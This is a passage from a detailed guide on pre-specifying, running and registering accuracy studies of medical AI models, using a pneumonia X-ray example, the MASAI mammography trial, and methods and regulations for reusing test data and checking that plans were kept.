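1. Write the analysis script. It reads each patient's number, model score and panel diagnosis, and prints every figure in the plan, including the confidence intervals and whether the study succeeded.
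2. Rehearse the script on data with a known answer.
3. Have the custodian run the frozen model on the test images, without the diagnoses. If the software crashes, the developers can repair it and freeze it again, because nobody has yet compared a score with a diagnosis.
4. Record the date of the plan and the hashes of the model, the script and the file of diagnoses in a public registry.
5. Join the scores to the diagnoses and run the script once.
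6. Keep the log of every run, including those that failed.

For the rehearsal, the team can start with the 1,000 invented patients from the first pneumonia study's table, for whom the script should print a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It can then shuffle the diagnoses among the patients in the tuning data. No model can predict shuffled diagnoses, so the AUC should be about 0.5. If the model flags 26% of all patients, it will flag about 26% of those labeled with pneumonia and about 26% of the rest, so the sensitivity should be about 26% and the specificity about 74%. A much better result means the script has a fault. For example, a script that sorts the scores and the diagnoses separately before pairing them will report a perfect AUC even on shuffled data.

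If the script crashes in step 5 before printing any results, the custodian can fix it and start again, and the log will show that nobody had seen any results. Watson and Holmes (2020), in *Machine learning analysis plans for randomised controlled trials*, recommend computational notebooks, which keep code and results in one document, together with a service such as GitHub that stores a dated copy of every change. They write about finding patients who respond differently to a treatment, but their advice applies here too. However, this history covers only the work that someone saved, and the team could have run the analysis on another copy of the data. A custodian's log is better evidence if the custodian holds the only copy.

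Developers can also use the log to help state whether they have ever accessed the test data, as Hofman and colleagues' second form requires. Some students who tried the form said this question could be hard to answer in practice.

### Problems found after the opening

A confirmatory result comes from the planned test, so the planned error rate (2.5% in the pneumonia study) applies to it. An exploratory result has no guaranteed error rate and needs testing on new patients. If something goes wrong after the team opens the test set, the team's response determines whether the result is confirmatory or exploratory.

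| Problem | Response that keeps the result confirmatory | Response that makes it exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the analysis script | Make the script follow the plan, rerun it, report both results | Change the analysis as well |
| Fault in the frozen model | Report the model as it was | Repair the model and report the new score |
| Fewer patients than planned | Apply the planned test and goal | Lower the goal, or enrol more patients after a near miss |
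| Missed primary endpoint | Report that the study missed it | Present another result as the main one |
| Errors in the diagnoses | Keep the original score as the main result | Recheck only the model's apparent errors and update the score |

A fault in the script is the easiest to handle, because the plan specifies what the script should have done. If the script matched 12 patients with the wrong scores, the team can correct the matches without making any new choices. But teams search hard for faults after a bad result and rarely after a good one, so they tend to correct faults that lowered the model's measured performance and miss those that raised it. Someone outside the team should therefore check the script after the test set is opened, whatever the result.

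Suppose instead that the frozen software turns all the images from one hospital upside down. The poor result there is a valid measure of the model's performance, because any hospital with the same type of image would have had the same problem. The repaired version is a new model. If the custodian's export had turned the images instead, the fault would be in the test, and the team could correct the export and rerun the frozen model.

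Enrolling too few patients makes a study less likely to succeed but doesn't invalidate it. With 150 pneumonia patients instead of 226, a model with a true sensitivity of 88% has about a 73% chance of success rather than 90%. The chance of a false success stays at about 2.5%, as long as the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the results. Adding patients after a study narrowly fails raises that chance. If a team fails with 226 patients, enrols another 226 and tests all 452 together, its chance of a false success is about 4%, because it has tested twice.

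If the model catches 190 of the 226 pneumonia patients, three fewer than it needed, its sensitivity is 84%, with an interval from 79% to 88%. The lower limit is below the goal of 80%, so the study failed its confirmatory test. The team can still report that the model did better in patients with a fever, as an idea for another study. This can be hard to accept. Two of Hofman's six students thought they should be able to keep updating their plans after a disappointing test, and the researchers had to explain that this would defeat the purpose.

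### Rechecking only the disagreements

Rechecking only the cases where the model and the panel disagree can raise the model's score but never lower it, as the earlier recheck of 120 pneumonia patients showed. The more mistakes the model and the panel share, the more misleading the new score is.

Suppose the model and the panel agree on 900 of 1,000 patients, so measured accuracy is 90%. The panel re-reads the 100 disagreements and changes 30 diagnoses to match the model, which raises measured accuracy to 93%. But if the model and the panel are both wrong about 25 of the 900 patients they agreed on, the model is right about only 900 + 30 − 25 = 905 patients, and its true accuracy is 90.5%.

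The FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests advises against this practice, known as discrepant resolution. Its example has 220 patients whose true condition is known. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. After a definitive test settles the nine disagreements, the apparent agreement rises to 219, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on. The revised table gives the new test a sensitivity of 45 out of 46, or 98%, when it actually detected the disease in 44 of the 51 patients who had it, or 86%.

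The score goes up even if the rechecking is worthless. The FDA notes that settling each disagreement by coin toss also improves apparent agreement. In the pneumonia example, coin tosses would settle about 50 of the 100 disagreements in the model's favour and raise accuracy to about 95%.

According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires a real reference standard and rechecking at least some of the patients on whom the two methods agree. The pneumonia team could re-read all 100 disagreements and a random 180 of the 900 agreements, mixed together so that the readers can't tell which are which. If five of the 180 diagnoses are wrong, about 25 of the 900 probably are, which gives the estimate of 90.5%. Because five is a small number, the true figure could be from about 87% to 92%.

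A simpler option is to investigate the disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, reports the retesting results but doesn't use them to recalculate performance.

Researchers still use discrepant resolution, although *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an example of how studies introduce bias. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compares two tests for respiratory viruses. For four of the viruses, the researchers retested only the samples on which the two tests disagreed, then judged both tests against the majority of the three results. This method could not reveal an error the two tests shared, because their matching results already formed a majority.

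### Amendments and deviations

An amendment changes the plan before anyone has seen the results, and is recorded with its own date and reason. One of Hofman's students forgot to specify how to average a metric over several outcome categories, and recorded the method on the second form before testing. A test that follows an amended plan is still confirmatory. A change made after the test set is opened isn't an amendment, even if the team calls the revised plan "protocol version 2".

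Later departures from the plan are deviations, and it is important that the paper disclose them. If it also gives the result of the planned analysis, readers can see how much the change mattered. Without disclosure, they will assume that the planned error rate still applies. Hiding even a harmless deviation is a mistake, because a reader who discovers it can't tell that it was harmless.

Authors can disclose every departure from the plan in one table. In this invented example, the pneumonia study ended early, and the model identified 186 of 210 patients with pneumonia (88.6%).

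| Plan | What the team did | Results known? | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol 226 patients with pneumonia | Enrolled 210 | No | Funding ended on 31 May | Chance of success 88% instead of 90%, if true sensitivity is 88% |
| Three doctors diagnose every patient | Two doctors diagnosed 40 of the patients | No | One doctor fell ill | Sensitivity 88.6% with or without these patients |
| Match scores by patient number | Corrected the scores of 12 patients and reran the script | Yes | Fault in the script | Sensitivity 86.7% before, 88.6% after |
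| No analysis by X-ray machine | Added one | Yes | Many errors came from one machine | Exploratory; main result unchanged |

Readers will scrutinise the third row most, because the team made the correction after seeing the result, and it improved the result. But the lower confidence limit is above 80% with or without the correction, so the study succeeds even if readers reject it. FDA also recommends reporting how many patients the investigators planned to test, tested, analysed and left out.

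### The MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and radiologists could see the score. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. A single radiologist might miss cancers, so the primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

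The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), went online three days before the trial started. The March 2024 version, from almost two years before the main result, defines success as an interval-cancer rate no more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The team would call AI support superior only if the rate was "statistically and clinically significantly lower". The second criterion is too vague because the entry doesn't say how large a reduction would be clinically significant.

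The team published three planned analyses.

| Analysis | Women analysed | Outcome per 1,000 women | AI support | Standard reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 2023 | 80,020 | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| Detection, February 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Primary endpoint, January 2026 | 105,915 | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

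In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported the safety analysis that their plan had scheduled for when 80,000 women had enrolled. The team could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only three cancers per 1,000 women. The analysis examined a different outcome from the primary endpoint and was used to decide whether to continue, so it wasn't an extra test of that endpoint. The AI group had the higher detection rate, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Lång and colleagues described the two rates as "similar". They also described how the cancers were distributed across the AI's scores, labelling that analysis post hoc and doing no significance tests on it.

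They published two versions of the protocol and stated that the second only clarified the wording. The registry gives the age range as 40 to 74, although the trial included some women up to 80. This is probably a small error in the registry form, because the registry's inclusion criterion is eligibility for the screening programme, which invites women who have had breast cancer until age 80.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported detection in the whole trial. Their result doesn't independently confirm the safety analysis, because it includes the same first 80,000 women. They give a reason for each of the 19 exclusions. The software failed to process 342 mammograms in the AI group. These mammograms had standard reading instead, but Hernström and colleagues still counted the women in the AI group. In a non-inferiority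 trial, counting women this way can make the two groups look more alike than they are, but 342 out of 53,052 is too few to matter much.

In this trial's registry entry, detection, a secondary outcome, was scheduled for 15 months and interval cancers, the primary outcome, for 43 months, because interval cancers take years to appear. Without that schedule, publishing the secondary outcomes years before the primary one could look like selective reporting. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, which reports another trial, also notes that the protocol scheduled some secondary endpoints first.

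*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the primary result. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 with standard reading, a reduction of 12%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The interval includes zero difference, so the trial didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The upper limit is within the planned 20% margin, so AI support was non-inferior.

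The trial only just met the margin. With so few interval cancers, equal rates in the two groups would have given an upper confidence limit of about 35% more interval cancers in the AI group, and the trial would have failed. To meet the margin, the AI group needed roughly 11% fewer interval cancers.

Some coverage presented the 12% as an established benefit. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, put "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in the headline of *MASAI RCT* (2026). ecancer reported that AI reduces "the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrongly reported "significant decreases". The p value, the probability of a difference at least this large if AI support had no effect, was 0.41, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

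Without a plan, the team might have presented sensitivity as the main result. It was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Screening found 338 of about 420 cancers with AI support and 262 of about 355 without, so the rise comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without benefiting the women. The registry lists nine secondary outcomes. If the team divided the 5% significance level equally among them, each would need a p value below about 0.006. The increase in detection rate (p = 0.0021) would meet that threshold, but the increase in sensitivity (p = 0.031) would not.

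## Using the same test set more than once

After opening a test set, a team would ideally test its next model on new patients, but collecting their data is slow and expensive. The pneumonia team's test needs about 1,130 patients, and three doctors have to diagnose each one, for a total of about 3,390 readings. If the team retrains the model every three months, testing each version on new patients would take about 4,520 patients a year. For some diseases, a new test set could not be ready in time however much the team spent. PI-CAI's organisers, for example, followed patients for at least three years to find cancers that the first examination had missed.

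Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that collecting new data is least practical when updates are small or frequent. The new test set might then cost far more than the update.

Reusing a test set does the most harm when earlier results guide later models. Teams that want to reuse one can limit what developers learn from it or account for that learning in the statistical analysis.

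### FDA's controls for detection software

In September 2022, FDA issued recommendations on reusing test data for software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. If a company has changed only how the software displays its marks, it may be enough to use new readers who don't know the earlier results. If the company has retrained the algorithm, FDA discourages reuse and encourages collecting new cases. A company that still wants to reuse cases should show that doing so doesn't unreasonably bias the results, and FDA recommends six controls for this reuse.

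| Control | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Draw test cases at random from a database that grows over time | Fitting the model to the patients in the last test, since many of them won't be in the next |
| Retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods | Favouring models that suit machines hospitals no longer use |
| Set a small fixed limit on how often each case is used | Building up knowledge of the same patient over many tests |
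| Put a "firewall" around the data, so that only summary results leave the assessment team | Retraining on individual errors, as the engineer did with the portable X-rays |
| Log every access, with the person, test conditions and results | Testing 20 models and mentioning only the best |
| Use new readers in each reader study | Doctors remembering the images from an earlier study |

The log lets a reviewer count the attempts on the test set, though it doesn't stop anyone from learning from the results. FDA also wants the company to keep an audit trail showing that no test cases leaked into training and that the algorithm was final before the test. The trail should list other algorithms tested on the same cases, including those whose results the company never reported to the agency.

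Summary scores still get through the firewall, and they were enough for the majority vote among random guesses to reach 69% on coin-flip labels. Random draws and the limit on each case's use make that attack harder, but only if the database is much larger than one test set. If the pneumonia team draws 1,130 patients from a database of 10,000, about 11% of the patients in one test will also be in the next. With a database of 1,500, about 75% will be. Random draws therefore give the least protection when a company is short of patients, which is also when it is most tempted to reuse them. FDA doesn't specify how small the limit on each case's use should be.

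Companies that reuse cases should report results separately for the reused and the new ones. Suppose half of the 226 pneumonia patients were in an earlier test, and the model catches 103 of these 113 patients (91%) and 96 of the 113 new ones (85%). The gap of six percentage points may mean that the developers tuned the model to the old cases, but a gap of up to about eight points could easily arise by chance. FDA considers the trend helpful even though the smaller groups give wider confidence intervals. In a test of this size, the comparison can reveal heavy tuning but not the three or four points that a team might gain by choosing among similar models. The result for the new patients is safer to rely on, although it is less precise than the combined result.

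### Thresholdout

FDA's controls mainly restrict who sees the data. Thresholdout, the method that Dwork and colleagues proposed, restricts the answers instead. Developers keep full access to the training data but can reach the test set only through a program. They can ask it for any average, such as the share of patients a model classifies correctly. The program works like this:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and add a little random noise to it. Also set a budget, which is the number of times the program may reveal a test-set result.
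2. For each question, calculate the answer on the training data and on the test set.
3. Add fresh noise to the threshold. If the two answers differ by no more than this noisy threshold, return the training answer.
4. If they differ by more, return the test-set answer with some noise added. Then reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold in step 1.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

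If a model is right about 90% of the training patients and 88% of the test patients, the program will probably return 90%, so the developers learn only that the test accuracy is close to that. If another model scores 97% in training and 86% on the test set, the program might return 86.7%, which is the test accuracy plus random noise. On a test set of 1,000 patients, one patient changes the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so noise of about one point hides any single patient's contribution. Using noise this way comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual.

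Dwork and colleagues tried the program on their simulated analyst with 10,000 useless measurements, whose classifier had scored over 63% on an ordinary test set when its true accuracy was 50%. With a threshold of 4 points and noise of about 1 point, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the test set over 100 runs. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because the program returns the training accuracy whenever it is that close to the test accuracy.

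A program that hid everything about the test set would also prevent overfitting, so the researchers ran a second simulation to check whether the analyst could still find a real relationship. They made 20 of the 10,000 measurements weakly related to the outcome, so that the best possible classifier would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

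In theory, even when developers choose their questions as they go, the number of test patients needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as it does for a fixed list of models. It also grows roughly in proportion to the budget, or closer to its square root if the budget is large. Developers can therefore ask many questions, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

The guarantee requires far too many test patients to be practical in medicine. Suppose developers ask 20 questions and want every answer within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Even with a budget of one, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof requires about 4.5 million test patients, whereas a fresh test set for each of 20 models would require about 26,700 in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment used lower ones. The experiment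 shows that the method can work on 10,000 subjects with one kind of analyst, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Neural networks often score close to 100% on their own training images, so nearly every question would exceed the threshold and use up some of the budget. The proof still holds if an estimate from another source replaces the training answer, so the pneumonia team could use an estimate from its tuning data.

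### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for competition leaderboards. If a model beats the best score published so far by more than a fixed step, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

Suppose the step is 5 percentage points and the best published accuracy is 80%. A model that scores 83% gets the reply "80%", as would a model that scores 60%. A model that scores 86% gets the reply "85%", and the next model then has to score above 90% to change the reply.

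This greatly reduces what developers can learn. The published score can never fall, and it can only be 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% or 100%. By the time a team builds its twentieth model, there are therefore at most 8,855 possible sequences of results, compared with more than 10⁴³ with exact scores on 200 patients. There are at most 42,504 models that the team might have built at any stage. By Hubis and colleagues' formula, about 2,870 patients are enough to have 95% confidence that all of these models score within 5 points of their true accuracy. That is roughly twice the 1,337 patients needed for 20 models fixed in advance, and far fewer than 26,700. Rounding can add up to 2.5 points of error to the published score.

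The Ladder also prevents the attack that takes a majority vote among random guesses. On 1,000 patients, a random predictor rarely scores above 55%, so if the published score starts at 50%, nearly all of the 400 predictors get the same reply and the attacker can't tell which to reverse. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a real Kaggle competition and found that the leaderboard remained useful.

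However, a coarse step hides real progress. An update that raises the pneumonia model's sensitivity from 85% to 88% would catch about seven more of the 226 patients, but with a 5-point step the developers would not be told of the improvement. A smaller step would reveal it but allow more possible sequences, and so require more patients. The Ladder also reports only the best model so far, which suits a contest better than a hospital that needs to know whether this month's version is safe.

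### Yes-or-no tests for small test sets

Feng and colleagues, four of whom worked at the FDA, wanted procedures for test sets of the size common in medicine. They thought the existing methods, which add noise or round the scores, needed far too many patients. Under their procedures, developers learn only whether each update passed.

The developers first define an acceptable update, for example one with a higher AUC than the original model. The procedure then limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of approving even one unacceptable update in the series, however the developers use the answers they get. It does this by dividing a fixed error budget among all the tests that might take place.

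Suppose the pneumonia team plans to test three updates on the same 226 patients with pneumonia. An update is acceptable if its true sensitivity is above 80%, and the team allows a 5% chance of approving any update that isn't. The second update may depend on whether the first was approved, so there are two possible second updates and, by the same reasoning, four possible third ones. With the first update, that makes seven possible tests, although the team will run only three.

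The simplest division gives each possible test an error allowance of 5% / 7, or about 0.7%. An update with a true sensitivity of 88% would then have about a 75% chance of passing. The team can improve on this by transferring an approved update's error allowance to later updates, as in this table.

| Test | Share of the error budget | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 88% |
|---|---|---|
| First update | 3% | 92% |
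| Second update, after an approval | 2% | 88% |
| Second update, after a refusal | 1% | 80% |
| Third update, after two approvals | 2% | 88% |
| Third update, after any other results | 1% | 80% |

The initial budget is 3% for the first update and 1% each for the second and third if all earlier updates were refused. If the first update passes, its 3% can be reused, with 2% going to the second update and 1% reserved for the third in case the second fails. If the second update also passes, its 2% goes to the third.

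The team can reuse the allowance from an approved update without weakening the guarantee. If the update was acceptable, approving it was not an error, and if it was unacceptable, the team has already made the one error that the guarantee counts, so a second makes no difference. When all three updates are unacceptable, for example, the chance of approving at least one is at most 3% + 1% + 1% = 5%. Without a budget, testing each of three unrelated updates at 5% would raise the same chance to about 14%.

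Feng and colleagues also take advantage of similarities between updates. One of their procedures calculates how far the results of different versions overlap and relaxes the later tests accordingly. In another, developers describe in advance how they would update the model if they never saw a test result. The closer the real updates are to this hypothetical series, the less correction they need. The reduction can be large, because 15 updates give 32,767 possible tests if they are chosen after seeing earlier answers, but only 15 if they are fixed in advance.

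The researchers first simulated a developer who was trying to overfit to a test set of 100 observations. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed updates were unacceptable. Testing each update at a 10% error rate with no correction led to at least one bad approval in 75% of the runs. By the last update, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. The procedures with an error budget kept the chance of a bad approval to the planned 10%.

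In a second simulation, a well-meaning developer retrained the model as new data arrived and submitted up to 15 updates for testing on 800 observations. Most updates were real improvements, so a good procedure should have approved many of them.

| Procedure | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Equal division of the error budget | 2 |
| Passing on the allowance of approved updates | 4.5 |
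| The same, adjusted for overlap between updates | 5 |
| The same, with a hypothetical series fixed in advance | 5.5 |

The model in use at the end had an average AUC of 0.80 with the last procedure and 0.75 with equal division. Most of the gain in approvals came from passing on the allowance, which requires only a table like the pneumonia team's. The more complicated adjustments together added only one approval.

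Feng and colleagues then used stored intensive-care records to update a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They trained the first version on 40 admissions, retrained it as others arrived, and tested up to 15 updates on the same 500 admissions. To pass, an update had to improve the AUC and predict about the right number of episodes overall. The procedures ranked in the same order as in the simulation, but the differences between them were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

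A yes-or-no answer leaves out information that hospitals want, such as the new version's sensitivity and its confidence interval. In the simulations, the required AUC improvement rose by 0.01 after every approval, which partly addressed this because each approval also established a minimum gain. The simulations used an error rate of 10%, and a team that chose 5% would approve fewer good updates. The guarantee assumes that the test patients are a random sample of the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. An error budget can't correct for test X-rays that are no longer representative because a hospital has bought new scanners.

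### Predetermined change control plans

A company in the United States generally has to apply to FDA again when it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that developers want to retrain regularly. In December 2022 Congress passed a law (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) that lets a company submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make changes consistent with it without a new application.

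FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024. According to King & Spalding, a law firm, it was largely consistent with the 2023 draft. FDA issued a revised version on 18 August 2025, as Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, reports. FDA's summary of the revised version describes the same three parts of a plan:

- the changes that the company intends to make;
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them;
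- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The pneumonia model's manufacturer might plan to retrain it once a year on new X-rays from the same kinds of patients. In the December 2024 guidance, FDA recommends that companies specify the study design, metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for each planned change. The manufacturer would therefore pre-specify, before training the new version, that the lower confidence limits must be at least, say, 80% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity.

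FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose an update passes if its sensitivity is no more than 3 percentage points below that of the version it replaces. Four updates could each lose 3 points and pass, lowering sensitivity from 88% to 76%. A comparison with the original would show the full 12-point drop.

If an update fails its test, the company should record the failure and not release the update. The FDA allows a new test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, say, a damaged file caused the failure. But companies have a much stronger incentive to look for such causes after a failure than after a success, so someone outside the development team should decide whether to repeat the test.

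FDA asks companies that intend to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the data. It leaves the choice of method to the company, which could propose the 2022 controls, an error budget or both.

The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan has legal consequences. According to the December 2024 text, a departure would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which means the company may not sell it across state lines. FDA can have such devices seized or seek a court order against the company. If the pneumonia update's lower limit for sensitivity is 79% instead of the planned 80%, the manufacturer can't release the update and explain the difference in a report. It can keep the old version, which doesn't count as a departure, or apply for authorisation of the new one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance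 on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 version of the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

### Which methods developers can use now

Change control plans are already part of regulatory practice, and FDA based some of its advice on its experience reviewing them. The 2022 controls are practical, since they need only a database, a log and a separate assessment team. But they are recommendations, and the company keeps the log, so outsiders can't easily tell how carefully the company followed the controls.

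Thresholdout is still largely theoretical in medicine, because its guarantee requires data from millions of patients and its good experimental results came from simulated data. The Ladder is easy to run and would have suited the lung cancer competition whose five-digit scores revealed the diagnoses. It is less useful for approving medical updates, where a hospital needs a decision on each version.

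Feng and colleagues' procedures fit that need better, although their evidence comes from simulations and one set of stored hospital records. The simpler version is ready for a hospital team to try. The team would write the error budget into its plan, and the custodian would test each frozen update and reply only "pass" or "fail". For everyday development, the team could use a separate hidden tuning set, as PI-CAI did, so it doesn't use up the error budget on models it doesn't intend to release.

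## How registries, journals and regulators check that the plan was kept

A team can write an error budget into its plan and then ignore it, so someone outside the team has to compare the plan with what the team did. Registries, journals and regulators each do part of this. They can check dates and documents, but they rarely have independent evidence of who looked at the data before the test.

| Body | What it asks for | What it can check | What it takes on trust |
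|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | A complete and consistent entry | Gaps, contradictions and the date of each version | That the entry is true |
| Journal | For trials, registration before the first patient consents | The paper against the registry entry and protocol | That the authors report every analysis they ran |
| Reporting guideline | Disclosure of the protocol, registration and model version | Nothing, unless an editor or reviewer uses it | The authors' answers |
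| FDA | Test data kept from developers, study protocols, the tested version | The company's documents | Much of the company's account of who saw the data |
| EU AI Act | Testing against metrics defined in advance | The company's dated test reports | That the company did not run earlier, unreported tests |

### The journals' rule and the studies outside it

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets the registration rule that many medical journals follow. According to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, investigators must register a trial in a public registry by the time the first patient consents to take part. The registration date is the day they first submitted the entry, even if the registry posts it later. Ethics committee approval does not replace registration. Editors may make exceptions, but these should be rare, and the paper should explain why registration was late.

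The rule applies only to trials, which ICMJE defines as studies that assign people to an intervention to measure its effect on health. Most machine-learning studies don't assign people to an intervention. ICMJE's FAQ page, *Clinical Trials Registration*, also exempts trials that measure only an effect on health workers. The rule would apply to the pneumonia model roughly as follows.

| Study | Registration required? |
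|---|---|
| The model reads stored X-rays | No |
| The model reads new patients' X-rays, but doctors don't see its output | No |
| Doctors read X-rays with and without the model, and only their accuracy is measured | No |
| Hospitals randomise patients to care with or without the model and compare their recovery | Yes |

ICMJE encourages but doesn't require registration of some studies, because the researchers don't decide which treatment or exposure people receive. That is a weak reason for exempting an accuracy study, because the researchers still choose the cut-off, the exclusions and the definition of disease. With stored data, they may also be able to try several of each before they write anything down.

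US law allows the registry to keep some device trials out of public view, in what is called the "lock box", until the FDA has cleared or approved the product. ICMJE doesn't accept hidden entries, so a company that wants to publish in one of its journals has to opt out of the lock box.

### What the registry's staff check

ClinicalTrials.gov accepts a study at any time, even after it has finished. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* say that US law generally requires the trials it covers to register within 21 days after the first participant enrols. A team that registers ten days after that enrolment can therefore comply with the law but break the journals' rule.

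Staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, read each entry before posting it. Their *Protocol Registration Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018) call for specific outcomes with a stated time of measurement, and list "Efficacy" and "Pain" as titles that are too vague. The criteria don't require a cut-off on a model's score or a success criterion, so the pneumonia team could register "sensitivity and specificity on the day of the X-ray" and leave most of its choices open. The reviewers also don't judge whether the study's design is sound and, according to the document, can't ensure that an entry is truthful.

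### How to read an entry's history

Investigators can change an entry whenever they like, but the registry keeps the earlier versions, as its help page *How to Read a Study Record* explains. A reader who sees only the current entry may be looking at a plan that the team rewrote last month. Checking takes a few steps:

1. Compare the "First Submitted" date with the study's start date. NLM Technical Bulletin's *Study Record Information Displays in the Modernized ClinicalTrials.gov* (2024) shows where to find it, under "Study Record Dates".
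2. Open the "Record History" tab, which lists every version by date.
3. Select the last version from before the study started and the latest one, then click "Compare". Deletions appear in red and additions in green.
4. Look for changes to the primary outcome, the time of measurement, the number of patients and the exclusions.
5. Compare the earlier version with the paper.

The list of versions shows only which sections changed, so a reader has to open the comparison to find out what changed within them. Data Lookout's *How to Get Alerted When a ClinicalTrials.gov Record Changes* (2026) gives the example of a trial in Rett syndrome. The list shows that the investigators changed "Study Status" and two other sections in July 2026, but a reader can't tell from it whether they recorded a year's delay or corrected a typing error.

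A change to the primary outcome is an ordinary amendment if the team made it before the first patient enrolled, but it deserves the most suspicion if they made it after the last patient's results came in. When a study uses stored data, the study's start date is less useful, and the reader needs to know when the team first had access to the diagnoses. The registry entry may not give that date.

### COMPare: sending corrections to journals

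Journals have the paper, the registry entry and often the protocol, so they could compare them before publication. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five leading medical journals did so, and whether they would publish corrections when someone else made the comparison.

The researchers examined all 67 trials that the five journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, in the last registry entry from before the start. They counted only undeclared changes as errors, because CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, allows investigators to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change.

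Of 97 planned primary outcomes, the papers correctly reported 74. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without labelling them as new. The team found discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journal a letter about each trial.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
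| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with the guideline, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries more a matter for the people who run the registries. Both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but the number of unplanned outcomes they printed makes that explanation hard to accept.

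*Annals* published the letters but disputed the method. Its editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", and that the discrepancies in the papers they had reviewed didn't justify changing any conclusions. They may have been right about those papers. Goldacre and colleagues counted every undeclared discrepancy and deliberately didn't judge whether it affected the conclusions. The editors were also right that registry entries can be unreliable. For one trial, Goldacre's team found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

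But some of the editors' own checks were careless. For a hepatitis C trial, the *New England Journal* insisted that a result reported as missing, the response at week 4, was in one of the paper's tables. The table gave the response in the fourth week of treatment, but the plan had specified four weeks after treatment ended. Goldacre's team recorded 756 discrepancies, and feedback from others revealed only two errors among them.

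These were randomised trials from 2015, and the journals may have changed their procedures since. But the trials were prominent and had public plans, so they should be among the easiest studies to check. For an accuracy study of a machine-learning model, an editor would also need to check the cut-off, the exclusions and the model version, often without a registry entry.

### Reporting guidelines

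Several guidelines list what authors should report about a machine-learning study. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models, STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers trial reports. Readers can use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge how likely a study is to be biased.

| Guideline | Relevant items |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Say where readers can find the protocol, or "state that a protocol was not prepared"; give the registration number, or "state that the study was not registered"; explain how the data were divided |
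| STARD-AI | Give the registration number and the location of the protocol; report cut-offs, "distinguishing pre-specified from exploratory" |
| SPIRIT-AI | "State which version of the AI algorithm will be used" |
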